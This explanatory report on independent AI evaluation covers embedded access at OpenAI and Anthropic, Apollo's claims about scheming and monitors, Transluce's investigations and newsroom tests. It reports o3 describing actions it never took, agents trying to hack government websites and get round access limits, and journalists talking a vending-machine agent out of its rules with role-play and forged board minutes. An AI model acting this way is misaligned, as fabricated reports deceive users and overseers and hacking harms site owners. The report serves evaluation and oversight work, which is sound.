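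Security is a stronger reason to limit access. Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards could help criminals, and each additional person with access to the weights is another target for spies. Anthropic gives misuse by malicious actors as one reason for keeping safety information private, along with the commercial sensitivity of facts about computing and training.

Customer data raises a different problem because it isn't the developer's to share. Businesses put contracts, medical notes and unreleased software into these models, and they did not agree to let an evaluator read them. The open letter accepts this limit. Without customer data, an evaluator will find it harder to check claims about how people use or misuse a product, unless the developer can supply anonymised records.

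All three are better reasons for withholding information from the public than from an evaluator who works on company machines under a confidentiality agreement. Customer data is the main exception.

### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection to relying on access in its title and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator who can open every file still has to decide what to look for and whether the findings support a conclusion. Readers may also trust a report more than they should because its evaluators worked on site.

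In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

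Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR could not tell which was right, even after about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Its overall estimate was therefore wide, and it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the historical one. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The access was still worthwhile because nobody outside could have made this estimate, but it is an expert judgement, not a measurement of AI's contribution.

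According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. If only one embedded team sees them, nobody else can repeat its experiment, and a mistake may go unnoticed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to turn access into evidence. The developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report the results publicly. Apollo's subject is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with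 confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

An evaluator would need training records to check the first claim, the model itself for the second, and logs of internal use for the third. To check the fourth, the evaluator could plant examples of hostile reasoning and count how many the monitors catch. One attempt is enough to refute the third claim, but an evaluator can confirm it only as far as the logs are complete.

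This approach makes a report easier to judge because readers can see what the developer claimed and how the evaluator tested it. But it also lets developers limit scrutiny by wording their claims narrowly or leaving out problems they would rather not discuss. Apollo reduces that danger by naming the claims itself. An evaluator also needs enough freedom to follow up on something outside the claims.

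METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the benefit of a specific claim. Anthropic had defined an early-warning threshold for AI research abilities. After reading the private version of the company's report and extensive internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A general verdict that the models were safe enough would have left out the finding about the threshold.

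UK AISI, a British government institute, has written that independent evaluations can verify companies' claims about capabilities and safety, but can't certify that a system is safe because the science is not yet mature enough.

### Who stays outside

Embedding is available to very few people. Anthropic took in six people from METR, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, with defined limits on what it may see. A university researcher who needs to publish data and methods may not be able to accept such terms. A small group with the right expertise for one danger may have no lawyers to negotiate a contract and no staff to spare for months. Both the METR and Apollo placements also required the developer's consent.

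Academics can inspect and retrain open-weight models without permission, and can test the public versions of closed ones. This lets them develop methods that embedded evaluators can use later, though a finding about an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one. The broader access that the open letter calls for would help these researchers more than another placement for an established evaluator would.

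Reporters face a more basic obstacle because confidentiality agreements conflict with their job. They will usually learn about an internal model from the evaluator's published report, the developer, or an employee willing to talk. But they can ask which models the evaluator tested, for how long, and what the developer removed. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so a reporter can expect an answer in that case.

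## What has Transluce checked, and under what terms?

Transluce is a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that studies how AI models behave. AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded it. Transluce's *Research*, a dated list of its publications, begins with their opening letter of 23 October 2024. They argued that AI companies have too strong a commercial interest to be the main judges of their own systems' safety. They also wanted the tools for inspecting models to be open so that others could check the tools too.

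Transluce has AI models do much of the reading because a small staff cannot read a million messages. One of its first tools was the investigator agent, a model that talks to another model to elicit a particular behaviour. Another tool, Docent, searches and compares large numbers of transcripts.

Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The forum is the coalition behind the AEF-1 standard and the September open letter on embedding, so readers can compare Transluce's own agreements with conditions it helped promote.

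Transluce's record is strong on how models behave and why they get the scores they do, but has much less on the limits of their abilities. Its publication list has 29 entries, including 11 on training AI models to oversee other models, 10 evaluations and 5 incident investigations. The evaluations include tests of truthfulness, strange behaviour and attacks on safeguards. Unlike METR's time horizons, none measures the hardest task a model can complete. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a researcher's job will learn more from METR or Epoch AI.

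### Actions that o3 never took

In April 2025 Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Its researchers and investigator agents held many conversations with the model, then used Docent to look for patterns in the transcripts. They found that o3 often described actions it had never taken. *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025) describes one case in which o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer, which it had no means of doing. In another, a user asked for a 512-bit prime number, and o3 confidently described the code and mathematical tests that had supposedly produced it.

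Transluce could recognise the MacBook story as false because it knew which tools the model had. An ordinary user might not know this, and the invented work would make the answer look more trustworthy. Whether the number is prime is easier to check, since any computer can test a number of that size in a moment.

OpenAI had already reported that o3 made false statements more often than its predecessors. On PersonQA, the company's internal test of facts about people, o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions, compared with 16% for o1 and 14.8% for o3-mini. The smaller o4-mini reached 48%. OpenAI attributed this to the new models' tendency to "make more claims overall", and a spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company was still researching the problem. That explanation fits wrong answers about people better than it fits a model's claim to have used a laptop that didn't exist. PersonQA could not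 have revealed the invented actions, because its questions aren't about what the model has done.

Investigator agents look for bad behaviour, so their transcripts cannot show how often a typical customer would encounter it, but the transcripts do show that a model's account of its own work is poor evidence that it did the work. Epoch AI encountered a similar problem in 2026, when two newer models overstated their research results.

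### Why a newer model scored lower

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead people. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complex tasks through a computer's command line. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, scored 43.4% with the same scaffold. Readers would naturally conclude that OpenAI had made its coding model worse.

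In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce reran the benchmark and found an even larger gap, 11.4 points. The rerun alone would have confirmed the decline, but Transluce also investigated why the runs had failed. It used Docent to match one model's failed runs with the other's successful runs on the same task, which produced more than 100 pairs. An AI judge wrote a short explanation of each failure.

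The older model tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it, and the newer one tended to run out of time during long jobs, such as training a model or installing large software packages. Transluce then counted the time-outs, without relying on the AI judge's opinion. The newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex, timed out in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The benchmark's instructions don't mention a time limit, so nothing prompted either model to choose a quicker method. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model led by 7 points.

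Transluce concluded that the time limit probably explained the lower score. It fairly compared both models on the same tasks, since otherwise the newer model might look better simply because it had finished only the easy ones. But leaving out the time-outs also leaves out many of the long tasks, so the 7-point lead doesn't show which model is better at those. Running both models with a longer limit would be a more direct test.

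The official scores still correctly measured what each model finished within the time limit. A buyer with the same limit might reasonably have preferred the older model, but a buyer who could wait had little reason to. Transluce found the explanation in less than an hour and published the transcripts so that others could repeat the analysis. The post also promotes Docent, so Transluce had a reason to choose an example that the tool handles well.

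### Chatbots and people in crisis

Transluce's broadest test of products concerned mental health. The evaluation, published on 31 August 2026, covered 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The variants dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Experimenting on people in crisis would be dangerous, so Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They had more than 50,000 conversations with the models, an average of about four between each user and each variant.

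Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Clinicians understand the effects of half of them well, but the other half are more exploratory and include helping with fiction about suicide when the details suggest the user is writing about themselves.

Newer models did much better than older ones and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as a piece of writing. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that helpful and harmful content increasingly appears in the same reply, so a reply that gives a hotline number can still contain harmful content.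 OpenAI told Axios that the results showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way.

Transluce deliberately made many of its simulated users difficult, so these percentages don't measure how often real users get a harmful answer. The comparisons between models are more reliable, since each model was tested with the same simulated users. Comparisons with older models are less certain, however, because the consumer apps may have had safeguards that the API, the interface developers sell to other software makers, lacked. Developers had already removed the older models from those apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API.

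Most evaluators test models through the API, but most consumers use the app, so the results of many outside tests may not apply to what consumers use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that pointed users to sources of help. Without the companies' cooperation, it would have had much weaker grounds for applying its results to the apps.

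OpenAI and Anthropic also searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. This protected users' privacy, but Transluce had to trust the companies' searches because it did not receive the conversations. Transluce published its own simulated transcripts, more than a million judging results and a template of its agreements with the three developers, so critics can check the scoring for mistakes and read the terms on which it worked.

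### Agents on government websites

Transluce did not need developers' permission for its investigations in September 2026, because AI agents had left traces on public websites. OpenAI had described its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders were finding activity that it had not disclosed. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Nolan (2026) then reported further cases in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

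Transluce published its first findings on 23 September in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The team searched the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses, and found that AI agents had used it to get around limits on their internet access. On three occasions in May and June, agents had also tried to hack the source of the data they wanted. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. The agents were apparently looking up ordinary information and turned to hacking when other methods failed.

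Cable and colleagues linked the Australian and Data USA attempts, based on shared targets, tactics and timing, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They were less confident in their evidence of similar activity in November 2025 than in the records from March 2026 onwards. They saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete and that they could not rule out successes elsewhere.

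On the day the findings came out, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. His announcement probably covered some of the same events. Public traces had been enough to discover the activity but not to establish its extent.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added more cases. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one basic hacking attempt that failed. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states from DeepSearchQA, Google's benchmark of difficult web searches, so the agents were probably trying to answer it. Anyone who graded only the final answer would not have seen how the agents searched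 for it.

More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". This suggests a link to OpenAI, but the tag alone is weak evidence because anyone can write one. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 recorded requests contained attacks, which apparently failed. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute these attacks to OpenAI. They found no case in their data of an agent gaining access to non-public information.

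Press reports blurred some of these distinctions. Cable and colleagues had called the hacking attempts "rudimentary" and used "aggressive" for a wider set of tactics, most of which stopped short of hacking. The headline of Fadilpašić's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) applied "aggressively" to the hacking attempts themselves. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026) had a plainer headline, and its summary made clear that the attempts had failed. Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) came out four days before Transluce's second set of findings, so Moon cannot have misread them, but nothing in them supports the word "infiltrated" for the American sites.

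A report can also be too cautious. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), which relayed another outlet's story, kept the word "rudimentary" and reported that officials had found no sign of compromise. But it expressed doubt about OpenAI's responsibility for the attempts in both countries, while Cable and colleagues had expressed that doubt about the Canadian attempts.

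Agents from companies other than OpenAI also behave this way. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post in which a volunteer found that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, though the volunteer did not establish that any had succeeded. In two other October posts, volunteers could not identify the model or who was running it, which is a common problem when working from public traces.

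### Six weeks inside OpenAI

Transluce also plans to examine OpenAI from the inside. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If those tests miss deception, a reassuring score on them means little. The pilot suits Transluce's strengths, but it will not measure the most that OpenAI's models can do.

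The team will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which is available only inside OpenAI, and to their raw chains of thought. It may also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's written case that its models are safe. It can use some of its own tools and tests on the models. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

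Transluce will take no payment for the pilot and had never carried out a paid evaluation as of early November, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible reasons to turn someone away, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic.

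Transluce has editorial control of its public report, but OpenAI will see the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI can ask to redact nearly all of it. On this point, Transluce has accepted weaker terms than those in the open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which it chairs. It can still tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

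The other restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model deceives OpenAI's staff, it would report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public. The Hugging Face attack shows why this gap is serious.

Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of management but is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the published terms do not provide for an outside arbiter.

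Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published three days after Transluce's announcement, named three other assessors: Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Transluce's six weeks are short compared with Apollo Research's four months.

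Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also complained that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Transluce's published terms do not mention staff interviews, so her criticism may apply especially to Transluce.

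OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but the open letter had offered a detailed starting point two months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. METR's team at Anthropic works on broader terms, so the limits at OpenAI are not simply a consequence of letting outsiders in.

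Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access than in the pilot, but they have not settled the details. The list of requests that OpenAI refused during the pilot will be an early sign of how much more access it is willing to grant.

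## Can a newsroom test an AI system itself?

A newsroom is unlikely to get the access that Transluce has at OpenAI, but many claims about AI concern products that anyone can open in a browser. Journalists were testing commercial software long before chatbots. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It compared the scores of people arrested in a Florida county with their later criminal records, and found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims fitted the data, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot normally meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

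### Testing chatbots on the news

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 on a task that journalists can easily mark. Its researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave the excerpts to ChatGPT Search, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek, two versions of Perplexity and two of Grok, and asked each tool to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries in all. To keep the task fairly easy, they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

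*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, found that AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT answered all 200 of its queries and named the wrong article in 134 of them, but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. The paid version of Perplexity gave more right answers than the free one but also more wrong ones, mainly because it declined less often. The same was true of Grok 3 compared with Grok 2.

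The researchers knew the right answer before they asked, so marking required little judgement. With 200 queries for each tool, the gap between Perplexity and Grok 3 is too large to be luck. The results for single publishers are much weaker evidence. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a content deal with OpenAI, but its true success rate on the paper's articles could plausibly be as high as about 45%.

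The same test gave some reason to doubt Perplexity's claim that it respects robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated programs it wants to keep out. National Geographic had blocked Perplexity's program, yet the free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from the magazine's paywalled articles. The researchers acknowledged that Perplexity might have found the information on other sites, so the result doesn't prove that it ignored the block.

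The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the quality of AI assistants' answers about the news, which is harder to mark. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They based the questions on real searches by their audiences, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and did not try to trick the assistants. In total, 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

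In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, though an answer could have a significant issue without being false. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for example when a cited page did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

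The test conditions were different from everyday use, and possibly easier. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do, and removed any technical blocks on it during the test. Project teams checked every significant issue that a journalist had flagged, which is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and used the report to ask regulators to act.

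On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Some of that improvement may come from easier questions. The second study needed so much coordination that the organisers had to choose the questions further ahead, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

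NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, published a newer test in August 2026. With NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, it put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Spotting a false premise is a different task from answering an ordinary question about the news, so this test cannot show how far assistants have improved since the EBU study. It does suggest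 that newsrooms will publish results that favour the developers.

All three tests relied on advantages journalists already have. Journalists know what their own articles say and what happened in the news, so they can recognise a wrong answer. They also need to test the same product their readers use.

### Testing tools for reporters

Journalists also know their own work well enough to judge whether a machine does it properly. Hilke Schellmann, a reporter who teaches journalism at New York University, described a test of AI summaries in CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). Her team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro the records of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. Three prompts asked for summaries of about 200 words and three for summaries of about 500 words. The team ran each prompt five times in each tool, producing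 120 summaries per meeting.

The team compared these with human-written summaries, which took three to four hours each. In the short format, every chatbot except Gemini did better than the humans, with more facts and almost no invented ones. The simplest prompt, a plain request for a short summary, got the best accuracy ratings. The long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions. Part of that gap may reflect different choices about what to include, since two reporters at the same meeting would not pick all the same facts. But the long summaries also contained more invented facts than the short ones.

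Schellmann's team had more trouble with a second test, of tools that search for scientific papers. They gave four award-winning academic papers to five tools, including Elicit, Consensus and Semantic Scholar, and asked for related work. They compared the results with the 31 to 79 works that each paper cited. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the cited works, and often none. Semantic Scholar once found about 50%, the best result.

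This comparison is less convincing because a tool might find a useful paper that the author had left out, and only a specialist in the field could tell. The head of Consensus objected that the company would not claim to outperform the work in award-winning papers. Checking whether the tools are consistent doesn't require a specialist. When the team repeated the requests a few days later, most of the tools gave inconsistent results, some with dozens of new papers. A reporter who relied on one search to learn the state of a scientific field could easily get a different picture from a second search.

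### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic invited The Wall Street Journal to be the first outside office to host Claudius, a version of its Claude model that runs a small shop. Andon Labs, a start-up working with Anthropic, built the system. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and haggled with staff in the office chat, while the columnist Joanna Stern loaded the shelves.

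The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) covers the next three weeks. While a handful of testers used the chat, Claudius kept to its rules and refused to order a PlayStation. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. A colleague accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

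Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until the same reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. The agents at first suspected a forgery but eventually accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

Anthropic had chosen the task, the model and the partner, so the Journal was not checking a claim on terms it had set itself, but the journalists decided how to attack the system and what to print. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the company's own staff had grown tired of tricking Claudius and that it wanted "an adversarial environment we didn't control". Anthropic got dozens of inventive testers and a prominent story. The test also gave the Journal's readers good evidence that determined people could talk this system out of its instructions, even after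 an upgrade.

The trial is weaker evidence about how such an agent would treat ordinary customers. At Anthropic's own offices, where staff had also tried to trick it, the improved shop had few loss-making weeks. Logan Graham, who leads the team that attacks Anthropic's own models, told Stern that the Claudius model had fewer guardrails than those its customers use. Outsiders had only Anthropic's word for both points, and the Journal could not have checked either with the machine in its office. A newsroom that accepts such an invitation can at least ask to run the same attacks on the public product.

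### Where newsroom tests fall short

AI products change faster than most newsrooms can test them. The EBU's broadcasters finished collecting the chatbots' answers by 10 June 2025 and published the results in late October. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT they had tested. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. Schellmann's results came out in the same month as GPT-5. The vending machine project had expanded into AI-run stores and cafes by the following June, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Old results remain useful as history, but a reader who wants to know what a chatbot does today needs the test date and model version, and preferably a repeat of the test.

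A newsroom can also be misled if it runs each prompt only once. The Tow Center put each excerpt to each tool once, and its researchers warned that anyone who repeated the exact prompts would probably get different outputs. This variation has little effect on an average over 200 excerpts, because the lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, but it matters a great deal when a reporter builds a story on one absurd answer. Running each prompt five times, as Schellmann did, is better and takes little time when the tool replies in a minute.

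Reporters can also draw too wide a conclusion from a narrow task. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports results from two groups of journalists who used photographs to test GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted for its visual reasoning. The Tow Center found a slight improvement in tracing when, where and by whom a picture was taken. Bellingcat, which investigates with publicly available material, found that GPT-5 was much worse than an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, at working out where a picture was taken. Judging only by its own test, the Tow Center might have told readers that OpenAI's claim was right, and Bellingcat that it was wrong.

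A newsroom cannot test some claims, however carefully it works. Reporters usually get a model when the public does, so they cannot test claims about it before launch, and they cannot test a model that stays inside the company. Most reporters also could not tell whether a model's advice on building a biological weapon would work in a laboratory.

### Should journalists build their own benchmarks?

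Many reporters choose AI tools by "vibe check", the industry's term for trying a tool for a while to see whether it seems useful. Jeremy Merrill of The Washington Post told Schellmann that he had given up on this method for his data projects: "Is it 60 percent accurate? Seventy? Ninety-five? You just don't know." He can't get that figure from developers' benchmarks because few of them include tasks like a reporter's work.

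Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center argued in CJR that journalists need their own benchmarks. They want the industry to share the cost of testing and individual newsrooms to write "fail tests" for the tasks they care about most. Lawyers and doctors have begun to build such tests for their fields.

In May 2025 researchers at Northwestern University held a one-day workshop with 23 practitioners, including reporters, editors, engineers and managers, to find out what a benchmark for journalism would need. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group discussed six uses of AI: extracting information, searching documents by meaning, summarising, converting material between formats, background research and fact-checking. The organisers had invited people with experience of AI tools, and five of the 23 worked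 at universities, so the group was probably keener on testing than a typical newsroom.

The participants mostly wanted to know how well a model would do the specific task they needed done. Some also hoped for a common benchmark that would help them decide whether to adopt a new model and put pressure on developers. They found it very hard to turn their own judgement into a score that would be valid for other people. For example, a summary for readers has to be engaging, while bias and the attribution of claims matter more in a summary that a reporter will use for research. Participants would accept lower accuracy from an internal tool than from one that readers see. They also said that professional values conflict, since a newsroom that publishes faster has less time to check.

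The greatest practical obstacle was getting data. A benchmark needs documents with answers that somebody has verified, and newsroom staff have little time to prepare them. Publishing the documents risks contamination, but if newsrooms keep them private, nobody else can check the result. When Li and colleagues later asked participants for internal material, some were willing to share it for research, but no organisation agreed to release it for a public benchmark.

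Many participants preferred a "cookbook", a set of worked examples that each newsroom could adapt. The Northwestern team built a prototype with three examples, all about extracting information. Each example uses a published investigation whose reporters had already checked the data by hand, such as The Markup's story about banned goods on Amazon. It has several models do the same extraction and scores them against the reporters' answers. One example also tests whether a model is unsure about the entries the reporters were unsure about. A journalist can run the examples as they are, or replace the documents, the prompt and the list of models.

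The cookbook seems more likely to succeed than a single benchmark for all of journalism, because it doesn't require newsrooms to agree on what a good summary is or to give away their files. A newsroom can avoid the risk of contamination from its public examples by using its own unpublished documents. A hundred checked documents would be enough to expose a bad tool, but not to distinguish a model that gets 90% right from one that gets 95%. Editors would also have to find out what the developer does with the material they upload, which Schellmann's team looked into for every chatbot they tested. Soma, a Columbia University instructor, already teaches journalists to build a set of test cases and compare prompts and models on it in the session *From Vibes to Scores*.

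### Working with researchers

A newsroom that lacks the staff for a large test can supply the question and have others run the test. Schellmann's project partly did this. Journalists worked with academics and research assistants from New York University and the University of Virginia, and with MuckRock, an organisation that helps people obtain government records. A charitable foundation supported the research. The journalists could say what a useful summary contains, and the larger team made it possible to mark hundreds of summaries.

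The New York Times had an outside start-up, Oumi, measure how often Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, are right. The Decoder reported that Oumi ran 4,326 searches drawn from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi tested the summaries in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

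Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the correct answers. They failed to support 37% of those answers in October and 56% in February. As a result, the share of all searches that gave a correct, supported answer fell from about 54% to about 40%. A test of accuracy alone would have shown only improvement. Journalists have a professional reason to check for support too, since readers who cannot verify an answer have to take it on trust.

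Google replied that the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA's questions do differ from much of what people type into a search engine, so the 91% may not hold for everyday searches. That difference matters less for the comparison between October and February, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

A newsroom in such a partnership still has to write its own account of the results. Oumi, an AI company with a business to promote, published its version under a much harsher headline, Webb's *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026). The figure is based on the data, since about half of the February answers were correct but lacked support from the linked pages. But a reader who saw only that headline could easily conclude that half of Google's answers were wrong, when 9% were wrong in the test.

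## How well does the press report claims it cannot test?

Newsrooms test few of the AI capabilities they write about. Reporters usually work from the developer's announcement and from comments by people who may not have used the model either.

### The launch-day story

A big launch usually starts with a briefing, where the developer presents its results to selected reporters and takes questions. Reporters often get the material under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. This gives them time to read it, but it also means many stories appear at once, when few people outside the company have tried the model.

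Scientific journals use embargoes too, but reviewers have already examined the papers, and journals generally let reporters show them to other specialists before publication. A launch post has had no such review. If the developer also forbids reporters to share the post, they can discuss its details only with the company and the early testers it chose.

After launch day, reporters have little incentive to return to the story. Outside tests may take weeks, and by then a newer model may be close to release. OpenAI released a newer model about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Some outlets do follow up. The Next Web corrected its comparison of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the older model's, but a reader who saw only the first story would still have the wrong comparison.

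### What studies of AI coverage have found

Researchers study news coverage with content analysis, sorting a sample of articles into defined categories and counting the articles in each. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models classify 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimate that 33% of the North American coverage was negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

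North American outlets seem to have been even more negative about other subjects than about AI, though only by a little. Piper and Pearman also classified 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about something else, and 41% of the North American ones were negative. Human raters found most of the keywords that the models identified relevant, but the results still depend on how language models classify news stories.

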